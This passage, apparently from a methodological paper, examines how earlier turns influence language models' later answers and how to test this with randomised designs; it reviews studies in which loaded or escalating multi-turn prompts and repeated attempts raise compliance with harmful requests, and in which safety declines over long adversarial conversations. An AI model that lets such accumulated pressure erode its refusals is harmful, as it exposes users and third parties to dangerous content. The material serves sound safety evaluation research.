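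Missing answers are a more serious problem. The software could not classify 7.1% of answers as "yes" or "no", mainly because Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6 often gave long conditional answers. The rate was 9.7% in fresh conversations and 6.3% to 7.4% in conversations with a history. Temkit filled in the missing answers to make the shift as small as possible, then as large as possible, and got averages of −0.025 and −0.32 standard deviations. After allowing for repeated items, the smaller figure would be indistinguishable from zero. That extreme case is unlikely because it requires every missing answer to reduce the shift. Still, the size of the shift is much less certain than the interval of −0.21 to −0.13 suggests.

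The shift was larger for items on which the model's verdict was already uncertain. The average score was −0.041 for items that always got the same verdict from a model in fresh conversations, and −0.135 for the most uncertain items. By analogy, a loaded turn may matter most for harmful requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

### Five turns, fifty turns and the position test

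Histories of 50 turns had almost the same average score as histories of five. The fitted slope was −0.00004 per turn, or 0.2 percentage points over 45 turns. Temkit tested no histories of one to four turns, so it is unknown whether a single verdict would have been enough.

The influence of earlier turns levelled off less clearly in one small model. In a separate test on code items, Temkit measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with "yes". For Llama 3.2 3B, this probability was higher after 50 turns than after five, by 4 points when the turns were mostly "no" and by 13 points when they were mostly "yes". GPT-4.1 Nano showed no clear change.

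An effect that stays flat from five to 50 turns fits both a permanent shift and the state model, in which five loaded turns bring the effect close to its maximum and it then fades quickly. Telling the two apart requires placing the loaded turns at different distances from the target question. Temkit did this with GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, using 50-turn histories with five turns skewed towards "no" and 45 turns of balanced verdicts. The average score was −0.36 with the skewed turns at the start, −0.39 with them at the end and −0.38 with them spread throughout. Temkit concludes that the position of the skewed turns does not matter.

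Another result in the same study undermines this conclusion. On the same code items, 50 turns of balanced verdicts with no skewed turns gave scores of −0.30 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.45 for Llama, an average of −0.375. The five skewed turns therefore had no visible effect at any position, so the test can't show whether their influence fades.

The same study provides better evidence that the content of a history matters. When Temkit replaced the 50 balanced verdicts with 50 factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, the scores were only −0.05 and −0.18. In both models, 50 turns of judging shifted the next judgment by at least 25 points more than 50 turns of trivia did. But the judging continued up to the test item, so this comparison doesn't measure fading either.

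Combining the two experiments would give a better position test. The tester would put five judging turns at the start or end of an otherwise all-trivia history. If the influence of those turns fades, the score should be close to the trivia-only score when they come at the start, and further from it when they come at the end.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* reports a near-zero correlation between distance and effect. This is some evidence against rapid decay, although it comes from conversations that had already gone badly.

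### Hiding or changing what the user said earlier

Researchers who can alter a model's internal computation can test the influence of a single earlier phrase. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) did this with eight open models from 2024 and early 2025, drawn from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. In the conversations, a user looks for something such as a hotel or restaurant and states requirements along the way, and the model must write a database query that meets them.

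The researchers chose requirements that the user had stated at least three turns earlier and the system had not repeated. They then blocked all later text from drawing on the words that stated each requirement. The share of correct values fell from 47–61%, depending on the model, to 20–24%. Blocking other phrases of the same length changed this share by less than one percentage point.

The researchers also replaced the models' internal representation of a stated value with that of a different one, as if the user had asked for the south instead of the north. The models then produced the substituted value in 58–67% of cases, compared with 9–12% before the change.

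For these models and this task, the two experiments rule out a carryover horizon of less than three turns. They don't show that a role-play request would influence a model for as long. A booking assistant is supposed to remember that the user wants a hotel in the north, but a model might reasonably treat an old role-play as finished.

Information can keep its influence even after the user has withdrawn it. Four turns after a user changed a requirement, hiding the original mention of the old value still cut the odds of that value relative to the new one by an average factor of more than 100 in every model. This influence caused some mistakes. Hiding the outdated mention corrected 17 of the 28 cases (61%) in which the smaller Qwen model had used an outdated value, and 47 of 121 (39%) for the smaller Llama model. Hiding random or unrelated text corrected only 7–11%.

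Dokme and Heck measured the influence of old and new values at each delay from zero to four turns after the change, but the results don't show how the influence of the same conversations changes over time. The number of usable cases fell from 727 to 334 as the delay increased, so the later figures describe a different set of conversations. Later repetitions of the values also remained in the model's context, so a model could rely less on the original mention of a value without relying less on the value itself.

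### Answers that reverse with the topic or the role

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model from 2025. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from this activity whether a yes/no answer was factual. They then replayed conversations and applied the probe at successive turns.

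In a conversation about whether the model was conscious, the probe still classified answers to general science questions correctly. On questions about the model's consciousness, however, it began to rate answers the researchers counted as false as more factual than the true ones. The model's accuracy on these questions fell from 86% to 36%, while its accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 95%. After a conversation in which the model claimed to be a god, its accuracy on questions about that conversation's subject fell from 78% to zero.

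The measured influence therefore depends heavily on the target question. A tester who used general-knowledge questions would conclude that these conversations had almost no lasting influence.

In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's readings swung back and forth as the model took each side. These swings don't fit a pattern of decay, constant shift or growth, and averaging over turns could cancel them out. They suggest that new text can reverse an earlier influence almost immediately, even while the earlier text remains in the history. The influence might return if the conversation went back to the earlier role.

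The form of the earlier text also matters. Readings changed much less after the model had told a science-fiction story, even one about a language model becoming conscious, so a role-play request and a story on the same subject may not have equally lasting effects. However, Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, some chosen for their dramatic content. A smaller version of Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, also showed little change.

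### Studies that appear to show little influence

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about patients competing for scarce medical treatment. They ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 configurations in total. In the main experiment, each model answered questions about many scenarios in a single conversation. The researchers then repeated the questions in separate conversations and reported that their findings were qualitatively unchanged.

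In both formats, the models usually chose between patients at random instead of favouring the patient whose behaviour had not contributed to the illness. But they did so in 83% of cases with the shared history and 64% without it, a difference of 19 percentage points, so the results are not evidence that history has no influence.

An average can hide the effect of earlier turns. On one set of questions with a seven-point scale, removing the history changed the average rating by only −0.04, but the changes for individual models and questions averaged 0.56 points in size. Some were increases and others were decreases, so they largely cancelled out. Across the whole check, 72% of 130 comparisons were statistically significant. That share is probably too high, because the tests appear to treat several scenarios from the same conversation as separate observations. The check also compares a full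 history with none, so it can't show how far back the influence reaches.

An older study, *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), gave seven models a 120-item personality questionnaire and tested the effect of question order on four of them, all released between 2022 and 2024. When the order changed, the personality profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo stayed stable, but those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed considerably.

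Earlier answers can influence a model's later ones even if their order makes little difference. Of these four models, the two GPT models showed the largest differences between answers given in one conversation and answers given separately. If most earlier answers push later ones in the same direction, their order may hardly matter even though their combined influence is strong.

The researchers also falsified the history by recording "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate" as the answer to every previous item. The models normally chose this option for two or three of the 120 items. With the falsified history, the two GPT models chose it about 30 to 35 times, and the other two models chose it every time.

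Another experiment by Sandhan and colleagues tests the effect of distance more directly. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo only the most recent questions and answers, then gradually increased the number. As the number grew, the answers moved closer to those given with the full history, which suggests that older turns still mattered. The researchers report this only as a graph of smoothed scores, so it doesn't provide an estimate of the horizon.

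A tester could adapt this method to current models by comparing the answers a model gives from the last five turns alone with those it gives from the whole history. If the answers are the same, the earlier text has no direct effect on them. It could still affect them indirectly through the replies that remain.

### What a balanced Latin square leaves unbalanced

Question order can produce a trend that looks like carryover. In one experiment, Temkit had three models judge all the clearly good items first and the clearly bad ones last. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth position. But the bad items should receive "no" anyway, so the rise might have occurred without any influence from earlier verdicts, as Temkit acknowledges.

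The balanced Latin square in *StochasT* avoids this problem. One such square for questions A, B, C and D uses the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each question appears once in each position and once immediately before every other question, but the square does not balance questions two places apart. A comes two places before D in the first order and two places before B in the last, but never two places before C.

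Suppose A raises the scores of later answers. The table shows how much it adds to each question's average score over the four orders.

| Influence of A on later answers | Added to A | Added to B | Added to C | Added to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 on the next answer only | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 two turns later only | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.20, then 0.10, then 0.05 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.0625 | 0.075 |
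| 0.20 on every later answer | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the influence appears only after two turns, the average score for C is 0.05 lower than those for B and D, even if the three questions are equally difficult. The imbalance is much smaller if the influence fades gradually. A permanent shift creates no imbalance between B, C and D, because A comes before each of them in two of the four orders. So longer carryover doesn't always distort comparisons between the other questions. Comparisons with A are distorted in every row, because A's influence never affects its own score.

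The calculation assumes that influences add up. If A matters only when B follows it, four orders can't balance all the combinations. The tester would need to use all 24 orders or choose an order at random for each conversation. *StochasT* recommends its square only for fairly independent questions and warns against it when answers depend strongly on earlier turns.

The study also reports two accuracy measures that give some indication of order effects. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model from 2025 that answers questions about images, averaged 57% accuracy across the different orders but answered only 38% of questions correctly in every order. The two figures would be equal if neither order nor chance affected the answers. The gap doesn't show whether the cause is the preceding question, an older one or the question's position.

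### An assignment that separates the three patterns

None of these studies measured the effect of the same loaded message after different numbers of turns in otherwise comparable conversations. They give good reason to doubt that the influence ends within one or two turns, but little basis for deciding whether it fades slowly or is permanent.

A tester could separate the patterns with conversations that all have 20 turns before the target question. The tester would randomly assign each conversation a loaded turn 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 turns before the target, or none. The other messages should be harmless and unlike the target question, because Temkit's balanced verdicts, though meant to be neutral, shifted later answers. The model should write its own reply to every message, so that the loaded turn can also affect the target answer through the replies in between.

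Comparing each loaded arm with the neutral arm gives the effect at that arm's distance. The effect shrinks with distance under decay, stays the same under a constant shift, and increases under growth. Every history has the same number of turns, so turn count can't explain the result.

The tester can then use a randomisation test to check whether distance matters. Under the sharp null, each conversation would receive the same score wherever its loaded turn was placed. The tester keeps the scores from the five loaded arms fixed, reshuffles the distances among those conversations, and recalculates the slope of compliance against distance. A negative observed slope suggests decay, and a positive one growth. If the effect might rise and then fall, the variation between the five compliance rates is a better test statistic than the slope.

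Detecting a ten-point difference between two distances takes about 390 conversations per arm when compliance is near 50%. Six arms therefore require 2,340 conversations and about 49,000 replies. Even if measured compliance were the same at the shortest and longest distances, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −7 to +7 points, so finding no slope would not rule out moderate decay.

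In this design, a distant loaded turn is also an early one, and a model may respond differently to the opening of a conversation. To check for this, the tester can always put the loaded or neutral message at turn one. The tester then saves the conversation at several later points and asks the target question in a separate copy each time, so that one target question can't influence the next. The history now gets longer as the distance increases, but the neutral conversations grow in the same way, so subtracting their compliance rate removes the general effect of length. If both designs show the same pattern, the position of the loaded turn is an unlikely explanation. All the scores from one saved conversation still count as a single unit.

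Even a clear decline with distance wouldn't prove that the influence had gone permanently, given how quickly the readings from Gemma 3 swung back and forth. To check this, the tester could end half of the histories in every arm with a message such as "carry on as you were". If the loaded turn has no effect after 20 neutral turns without this message but a clear effect with it, the neutral turns only suspended the influence, and a later message in a switchback experiment could bring it back.

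## Whether valid inference survives prompts that react to the model

Most of the experiments described so far fix the user's messages in advance or choose them by coin flip, regardless of the model's replies. Red-teamers rarely do this. They may press harder after a refusal or ask for the rest after a partial answer. A simulated user, which is a language model that reads the conversation so far and writes the next message, also responds to the replies, but automatically. Choosing messages based on the model's replies is called adaptive prompting.

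*SimulatorArena* (2025) criticises benchmarks such as MT-Bench for using pre-written user messages, which make conversations unnatural and shallow. This is a good reason to write messages that react to the model. But later messages are then no longer assigned at random, because they depend partly on the model's own behaviour. Compliance may therefore differ after two kinds of message simply because the tester sent them in different kinds of conversation.

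Adaptive prompting doesn't invalidate the test if the tester randomises one early message and scores one later answer, because the simulated user's reactions are part of the effect being measured. It becomes a problem when the tester wants to measure the effect of a message that was itself a reaction to the model's reply.

### Escalating only after a refusal

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 two-turn conversations. Half are on permissive topics, where the model complies with probability 0.8 at every turn, and half are on strict topics, where it complies with probability 0.2. The tester escalates, by making the second message more insistent, only if the model refused the first request. Escalation has no effect at all. On average, the results are:

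| Topic | First reply | Second message | Conversations | Compliant second replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Refused | Escalated | 100 | 80 |
| Strict | Refused | Escalated | 400 | 80 |
| Permissive | Complied | Ordinary | 400 | 320 |
| Strict | Complied | Ordinary | 100 | 20 |

The model complies in 160 of the 500 conversations with escalation (32%) and in 340 of the 500 without it (68%). Escalation appears to lower compliance by 36 points only because most refusals come from strict topics. If the tester had escalated only after compliance, escalation would have appeared to raise compliance by the same amount. Running more conversations would not reduce either error.

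Comparing conversations on the same kind of topic would remove the bias, but testers usually don't know everything that makes a model more or less permissive. Comparing conversations with the same first reply is impossible here, because the tester escalated after every refusal, so the data contain no information about how the model would have responded to an ordinary message instead.

### Reacting with known probabilities

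Inference can still be valid when the tester reacts to the model, as long as each message is chosen partly at random. Suppose the tester's program escalates with probability 3/4 after a refusal and 1/4 after compliance, and logs the probability of each message it sends. The analysis then weights each conversation by one divided by the probability of the message it received.

| First reply | Second message | Conversations | Compliant second replies | Weight | Weighted compliant replies |
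|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | Escalated | 375 | 120 | 4/3 | 160 |
| Refused | Ordinary | 125 | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| Complied | Escalated | 125 | 85 | 4 | 340 |
| Complied | Ordinary | 375 | 255 | 4/3 | 340 |

Without weights, the compliance rates are 41% with escalation and 59% without it, so the bias is half as large as before but still serious. Weighting gives each kind of message 500 compliant replies out of 1,000, so the expected difference is zero. The weighted estimate is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator from the experiments that randomised turns. The earlier proof that it is unbiased already allowed the probability to depend on previous replies.

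The estimate becomes less precise as the probability of escalation, p, moves away from 1/2. If escalation has no effect, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)]. This quantity is 4 for a fair coin and 5.33 when p is 3/4 or 1/4, so the tester needs a third more conversations for the same precision. With probabilities of 95% and 5%, the tester needs more than five times as many as with a fair coin.

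The logged probability must be the one the program used. If an automatic classifier labelled a reply as a refusal and a human grader later disagrees, the weight should still be based on the classifier's label, because the program used that label to set the probability.

Neither a human red-teamer nor a tester who lets a language model write freely can state the probability that a particular message would be written. But either could write two versions of the next message that fit the conversation, one escalated and one ordinary, and choose between them at random with known probabilities.

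A tester may also adapt from one conversation to the next, for instance by using the loaded message that has worked best so far more often. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) covers such experiments and lets the probability of choosing each option depend on earlier results in any way, as long as every option always has some chance of being chosen.

### Several reacting turns

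The general theory comes from James Robins, who from 1986 onwards studied treatments that people receive repeatedly. For example, earlier doses of a drug may affect a patient's blood test results, which the doctor then uses to set later doses. *Optimal Balancing of Time-Dependent Confounders for Marginal Structural Models* (2018) sets out two conditions for estimating the effect of a whole course of treatment. Given the recorded past, each treatment must be independent of the potential outcomes, and every treatment must have a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

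Robins called the first condition sequential randomisation. In medical records it is an assumption. According to *Instrumental Variable Estimation of Marginal Structural Mean Models for Time-Varying Treatment* (2020), it holds when the data recorded up to each point capture everything that systematically links treatment to outcome. A doctor who changes treatment because a patient looks tired, without recording the tiredness, would violate it. In an AI test, the condition holds by design if a program draws each message using logged probabilities. Bojinov and Shephard set a similar condition for their trading experiments. Their condition also rules out probabilities that depend on what would have happened under a different sequence of assignments.

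When several turns react, the weight for a sequence of messages is one divided by the product of their probabilities. If the first message had a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/4, the conversation gets a weight of 8. Five messages with a probability of 1/4 each give a weight of 1,024, so a few unusual conversations can dominate the estimate. Keeping the odds close to even or letting only a few turns react works better for long conversations.

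*Adjusting for Unmeasured Confounding in Marginal Structural Models with Propensity-Score Fixed Effects* (2021) credits Robins with showing that weighting avoids two biases. These come from ignoring the earlier replies, as in the escalation example, and from holding them fixed when they result from an earlier message.

Suppose the tester tosses a fair coin to decide whether the first message is loaded or neutral. On strict topics, the loaded message raises first-turn compliance from 20% to 50%. It never affects the second reply, so second-turn compliance is the same in both arms, at 50%. Now suppose the tester compares only conversations with the same first reply.

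| First reply | Second-turn compliance after a loaded first message | After a neutral first message |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 37% | 32% |
| Complied | 57% | 68% |

The loaded message now appears to have an effect in both rows, even though it doesn't change any second reply. This is because it moves some strict conversations from the first row to the second, which changes the mix of topics in each. Weighting avoids this problem because it uses the earlier replies only to work out the odds of later messages.

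### What a randomisation test must redraw

When prompts react to the model, an analyst using Fisher's test has to rerun the tester's rule for choosing messages. The analyst keeps the recorded scores, as usual, and redraws each message with the probability that the rule gives it. In the example, the redrawn message escalates with probability 3/4 after a recorded refusal and 1/4 after recorded compliance.

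When the odds of an escalated message depend on the model's last reply, the possible sequences of messages are not equally likely. Suppose the tester escalates with probability 3/4 after a refusal and 1/4 after a compliant answer, and a conversation's first three replies are a refusal, a compliant answer and another refusal. The next three messages then have a (3/4)³, or 42%, chance of being "escalated, ordinary, escalated" and a (1/4)³, or 1.6%, chance of being the opposite. If the odds also depend on earlier messages, for example because the tester never escalates twice in a row, the analyst has to redraw the turns in order and recalculate the odds at each turn from the messages already redrawn.

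Ordinary reshuffling would produce far too many false positives. With 100 conversations and escalation that does nothing, the unweighted difference averages −18 points while reshuffled differences average zero, so a two-sided test at the 5% level would reject about 44% of the time. If the redraws follow the rule, they also average about −18 points, so even the unweighted difference gives a valid test.

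Nair and Janson (2023), in *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*, describe several earlier tests, including Bojinov and Shephard's, that rerun the assignment rule on the recorded replies. They point out that these tests have no power if the rule has no randomness. For example, rerunning "escalate after every refusal" produces the same messages every time, so the p-value is always 1.

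Their own test generates redraws in other ways and weights each one by how likely the rule was to produce it. It can have power even when the rule is deterministic, because in some settings the analyst can also reorder the data. Reordering is valid only if each outcome depends on the present context and treatment alone, the contexts don't depend on the past, and neither the distribution of contexts nor the way outcomes depend on context and treatment changes over time. Successive turns of a conversation don't meet these conditions, but separate conversations with a fixed model can if the tester draws each topic at random. The method therefore suits a tester who adapts between conversations better than one who adapts within them.

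If a simulated user reacts to the wording of replies and not just their scores, rerunning the rule over several turns also assumes that earlier messages don't change that wording. Escalation might make refusals more apologetic without changing their scores, and the simulated user might press harder after an apology. The recorded replies would then give the wrong odds for a redrawn sequence. Bojinov and Shephard's framework treats anything the experiment can change as a secondary outcome, so the sharp null has to cover the wording too. It is simpler to let the odds depend only on the recorded scores. The problem doesn't arise if the tester randomises just one turn in each conversation, because everything that determined the odds came before the redrawn message.

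Prompts that react to the model also undermine tests that redraw an early message while holding later ones fixed, including the exact test of a carryover horizon. Suppose a loaded first message raises compliance at turn one from 20% to 80%, and the tester then escalates with the usual odds. Escalation follows 35% of loaded first messages and 65% of neutral ones, so among conversations with escalation, the first message is no longer equally likely to be loaded or neutral. The analyst can't calculate the correct odds for each conversation, because those odds depend on how the model would have replied to the first message it didn't receive. A tester who plans to use such a test should make the odds of the later messages independent of the model's replies.

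Adapting between batches of conversations needs similar care. *Selective Randomization Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2024) allows recruitment and treatment in later stages to depend on earlier results, as long as they depend only on data already observed. For example, a tester might try a loaded turn on software and medicine, then continue only with the topic where it seemed to do more damage. A different assignment in the first batch could have led to the other topic, so one valid approach is to keep only the redraws of that batch that would have led the tester to make the same choice.

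### The effect of a policy and the effect of a message

Fresh and Shin separate several questions that researchers studying conversations tend to treat as one. When a model is being tested, the simulated user takes the place of the chatbot in their experiments, and the tested model takes the place of the person.

| Effect of | What differs between the arms | Does randomisation identify it? |
|---|---|---|
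| An assigned condition | Everything that comes with the condition | Yes |
| An opening message | The first message | Yes, if the tester randomises that message |
| A policy | The rule for choosing each message from the history | Yes, if the tester randomises the rule and it works the same way in every conversation |
| A single later message | One message after a given history | Only if the tester also randomises at that turn |
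| A realised conversation | The whole transcript | No |

Estimating a policy effect is the simplest way to handle prompts that react to the model. The tester randomly assigns half of the conversations a simulated user that escalates after every refusal and the other half one that never escalates. In the example, second-turn compliance is 50% under both policies, so the estimated effect is correctly about zero. The tester doesn't need to log probabilities within the conversation, and the escalation rule can be deterministic. The policy effect is also what a developer needs to measure to learn how a model responds to persistent users, though it doesn't show which message made the difference.

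The policy must not change from one conversation to the next. Fresh and Shin give the example of a chatbot that breaks this requirement by learning which arguments work on sceptical people and using them on later respondents. A simulated user that keeps notes on successful wording across conversations would also break it, and the estimate would no longer describe a fixed policy.

Assignment to a policy can't show the effect of the conversation that took place. Fresh and Shin imagine a therapist and an internet troll both assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down, while the troll starts a fight. Comparing the calm transcript with the hostile one would mix the effect of hostility with the differences between the two people. Similarly, model conversations with five escalations differ from those with one partly because they were harder to begin with.

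One possible fix is to use the assigned policy as an instrument, meaning a source of random variation in the feature of interest. If that feature is the number of escalations, the policy must affect compliance only through that number. This assumption is hard to defend because a policy that escalates more will probably also change the length, tone and content of the conversation.

The effect of a single message is easier to study in a language model than in a person. Fresh and Shin warn that even a full transcript may miss beliefs or moods that shape both what a person says and the outcome. A language model used through the developer interface has no such hidden past, so two conversations with identical histories, including any stored reasoning, are comparable. No two long conversations are identical, so replay copies one history and sends each copy a different next message.

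### Simulated users who become different people

A simulated user may also change in ways that a real person could not. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with two health-coaching chatbots and a simulated user introduced only as a 30-year-old man. The language model playing the user may write like a serious athlete if the chatbot uses technical language, and like someone less active if the chatbot speaks in general terms. The two arms start with the same description but end up with different people, which Lin and colleagues call user drift.

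Random assignment normally balances characteristics such as fitness across groups because people have them before the experiment begins. When a language model simulates the user, it fills in missing details from the whole conversation, including the part that the experiment varied. The treatment can therefore influence which characteristics the user appears to have had all along.

To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about characteristics that the treatment should not affect, such as race. They measure the distance between the two arms' answers with:

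TVD = ½ Σ |P(answer after treatment) − P(answer after control)|

Suppose 30% of simulated users say they are doctors after a loaded turn and 10% after a neutral one. The distance between the two arms is ½(0.20 + 0.20), or 0.20. Even without drift, chance would produce an average distance of about 0.06 if each arm had 50 simulated users and a true share of 20%. A tester can allow for this by repeatedly reshuffling users between the arms and recalculating the distance.

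Drift in the simulated user's identity limits what the tester can conclude, but the randomisation is still valid. The experiment measures how the loaded turn changes the model's behaviour when this particular simulator plays the user, not what would happen with a real user whose identity stays the same. For example, if the loaded turn makes the simulated user sound like a doctor, the model may answer a medical question more freely because the user's profession appears to have changed.

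Lin and colleagues reduce drift by adding details to the description of each simulated user. They draw possible details equally from both arms and give each user the same details in either arm. Details relevant to the treatment and outcome helped, but less relevant ones had inconsistent effects and sometimes made the bias worse.

### Stopping at the first success

Red-teamers often stop once the model has complied, which can make a model seem to become safer during a conversation. In the example with permissive and strict topics, suppose the tester repeats the request until the model complies. Among the conversations that reach each turn, the compliance rate is 50% at turn one, 32% at turn two, 24% at turn three and 21% at turn four. The model's chance of complying stays the same within each conversation, but the overall rate falls because most of the permissive conversations end early, leaving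 mainly strict topics.

Stopping can also distort an average. Suppose every reply has a 20% chance of compliance and the tester makes up to five requests, stopping at the first success. If the tester calculates the share of compliant replies in each conversation and averages these shares, the result is 36%. A conversation that succeeds on the first request stops with a share of 100%, while one that starts with failures continues, and those failures lower its share even if it later succeeds.

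Neither problem arises if the outcome is whether the model complied within five requests. Stopping once it has complied saves money without changing the score. The limit has to be the same in both arms. If every request has a 10% chance of success, a limit of ten gives a success rate of 65% and a limit of five gives 41%. A tester who wants the compliance rate at each turn should continue every conversation to the same length, even after the model complies.

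The rule for ending the whole experiment also affects the false positive rate. A tester who calculates a p-value at five equally spaced points and stops as soon as one falls below 0.05 has about a 14% chance of a false positive.

### What counts as an attempt

Differences in the number of attempts have distorted published comparisons of attack methods. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a tester gets the model to comply. In one study of an older open model, Llama 2 13B Chat, a new method succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for an existing one. The new method selected the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the existing method was scored on a single reply.

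If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, which is 98% when p = 0.01 and K = 392. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the study to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for the other. The new method might still be better, but we can't tell from those two numbers.

They also tested repetition alone by sending each of 160 unaltered requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 methods that also allowed about 50 attempts, the best had a reported success rate of 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is approximate, but plain repetition is the baseline that other methods have to beat. For a test of carryover, the equivalent baseline is a neutral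 arm with as many requests as the loaded arm.

Even with equal attempts, an automatic judge's errors can create a difference between the arms. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each comply half of the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. The measured compliance rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge wrongly flags more safe replies from the first system and misses more harmful replies from the second. A loaded turn could create a similar difference by changing how replies are written. Replies in a role-play voice, for example, may be harder to judge, so the tester should check the judge's errors separately in each arm.

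Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, counts a hundred messages from an expert red-teamer as one trial if the expert chose each message in light of the last reply. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Counting each message as a trial would greatly exaggerate the evidence from a campaign that found nothing.

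Counting the red-teamer's hundred messages once is right for a conclusion about what the whole procedure can find. But they count once only because nobody randomised them. If a coin with known odds had chosen each message, they would still count as separate assignments.

Kaur also shows that a high success rate doesn't make a procedure informative. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because a failure has a 10% chance with an unsafe model and a 90% chance with a safe one. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, a failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To estimate the real rates, a tester would have to run the same procedure on models known to be safe or unsafe, which developers almost never report doing.

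### Conversations with 51 replies

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, studied prompts that react to the model over much longer conversations than most safety tests use. They tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of the model being tested played a user who kept pursuing the request, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply.

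Each short conversation contained six replies from the tested model. At each step, the researchers generated two continuations and followed both, which gave 2,048 paths from one opening request. They repeated this with ten random seeds. Each long conversation contained 51 replies and followed a single path, and the researchers ran 2,500 of these for every combination of model and request. The table gives the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

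| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These figures are rates for individual replies, so the decline isn't just because the model had more chances to fail. The conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply, so permissive conversations didn't drop out. The decline is too large and consistent to dismiss as noise, although two requests can't show how common it is. The thousands of short paths provide less evidence than their number suggests, because paths from the same opening share many of their early replies.

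It is harder to tell why safety declined. The conversation history may have weakened the model's resistance, or the simulated user may have got better at eliciting unsafe replies. Salmani and Lewis also applied the classifier to the user's messages. In the long conversations, these generally became safer while the model's replies became less safe, so more openly harmful requests can't explain the decline.

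But a message can look harmless and still serve a harmful goal. "Please continue" is safe on its own, but it may be a request for the next part of a dangerous answer. Salmani and Lewis therefore don't attribute the whole decline to accumulated context. The number of turns, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies all change together during a conversation, and their experiment doesn't separate them. The classifier may also contribute to the decline, because a long hostile conversation can influence how it labels the latest reply. The models are also hard to compare because each one faced a user played by a copy of itself. Gemma's lower scores could reflect weaker resistance or a more persuasive user, and Salmani and Lewis say they did not set out to rank the models.

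Random assignment could separate some of these causes. A tester could run conversations in pairs that start with the same request, and toss a coin to decide which one the simulated user reacts to. The other would receive the same messages, whatever the model replied. If safety fell as far in both, tailoring each message to the last reply would not explain the decline. If it fell further in the first, the difference would show how much the tailoring added. But as in a replay with recorded user messages, some messages would refer to things the model never wrote in the second conversation, so part of the difference could come from that conversation no longer making sense.

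## Whether a model's own randomness undermines the test

A tester can send a model the same history twice and get a refusal the first time and compliance the second. The methods of Fisher and Neyman, as described so far, treat Y(1) and Y(0) as fixed numbers. If chance inside the model also affects the score, each message can produce a range of scores, and the meaning of "no effect" is less clear. The randomisation test still works as long as chance operates the same way in both arms, but rejecting the null means something slightly different.

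### Why the same text can get two answers

Most of the variation in a model's output is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program called a sampler picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice depends on chance. At temperature zero, the sampler always picks the most probable token.

Answers can vary even then, because computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change how the software carries out its sums. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the small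 differences spread through later steps of the calculation. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks. The model then generates the rest of its answer from different text.

A random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws, fixes the sampler's choices, but the model's arithmetic can still vary with batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes server software that removes this variation. This helps testers who run an open model themselves, but customers of a commercial service don't control how the company batches their requests.

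### Three meanings of "no effect"

Let U be everything random in a run, and let pᵢ(1) and pᵢ(0) be the probabilities that conversation i ends in compliance after the loaded turn and after the neutral turn. There are three hypotheses, each weaker than the one before.

| Hypothesis | What it requires | Example where it holds but the stricter one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | With the same U, each conversation gets the same score after either message | – |
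| Same distribution | pᵢ(1) = pᵢ(0) in every conversation | The chance is 50% after either message, but some draws give compliance after one and refusal after the other |
| Same average | The pᵢ(1) and the pᵢ(0) have the same mean | One conversation goes from 30% to 50% and another from 50% to 30% |

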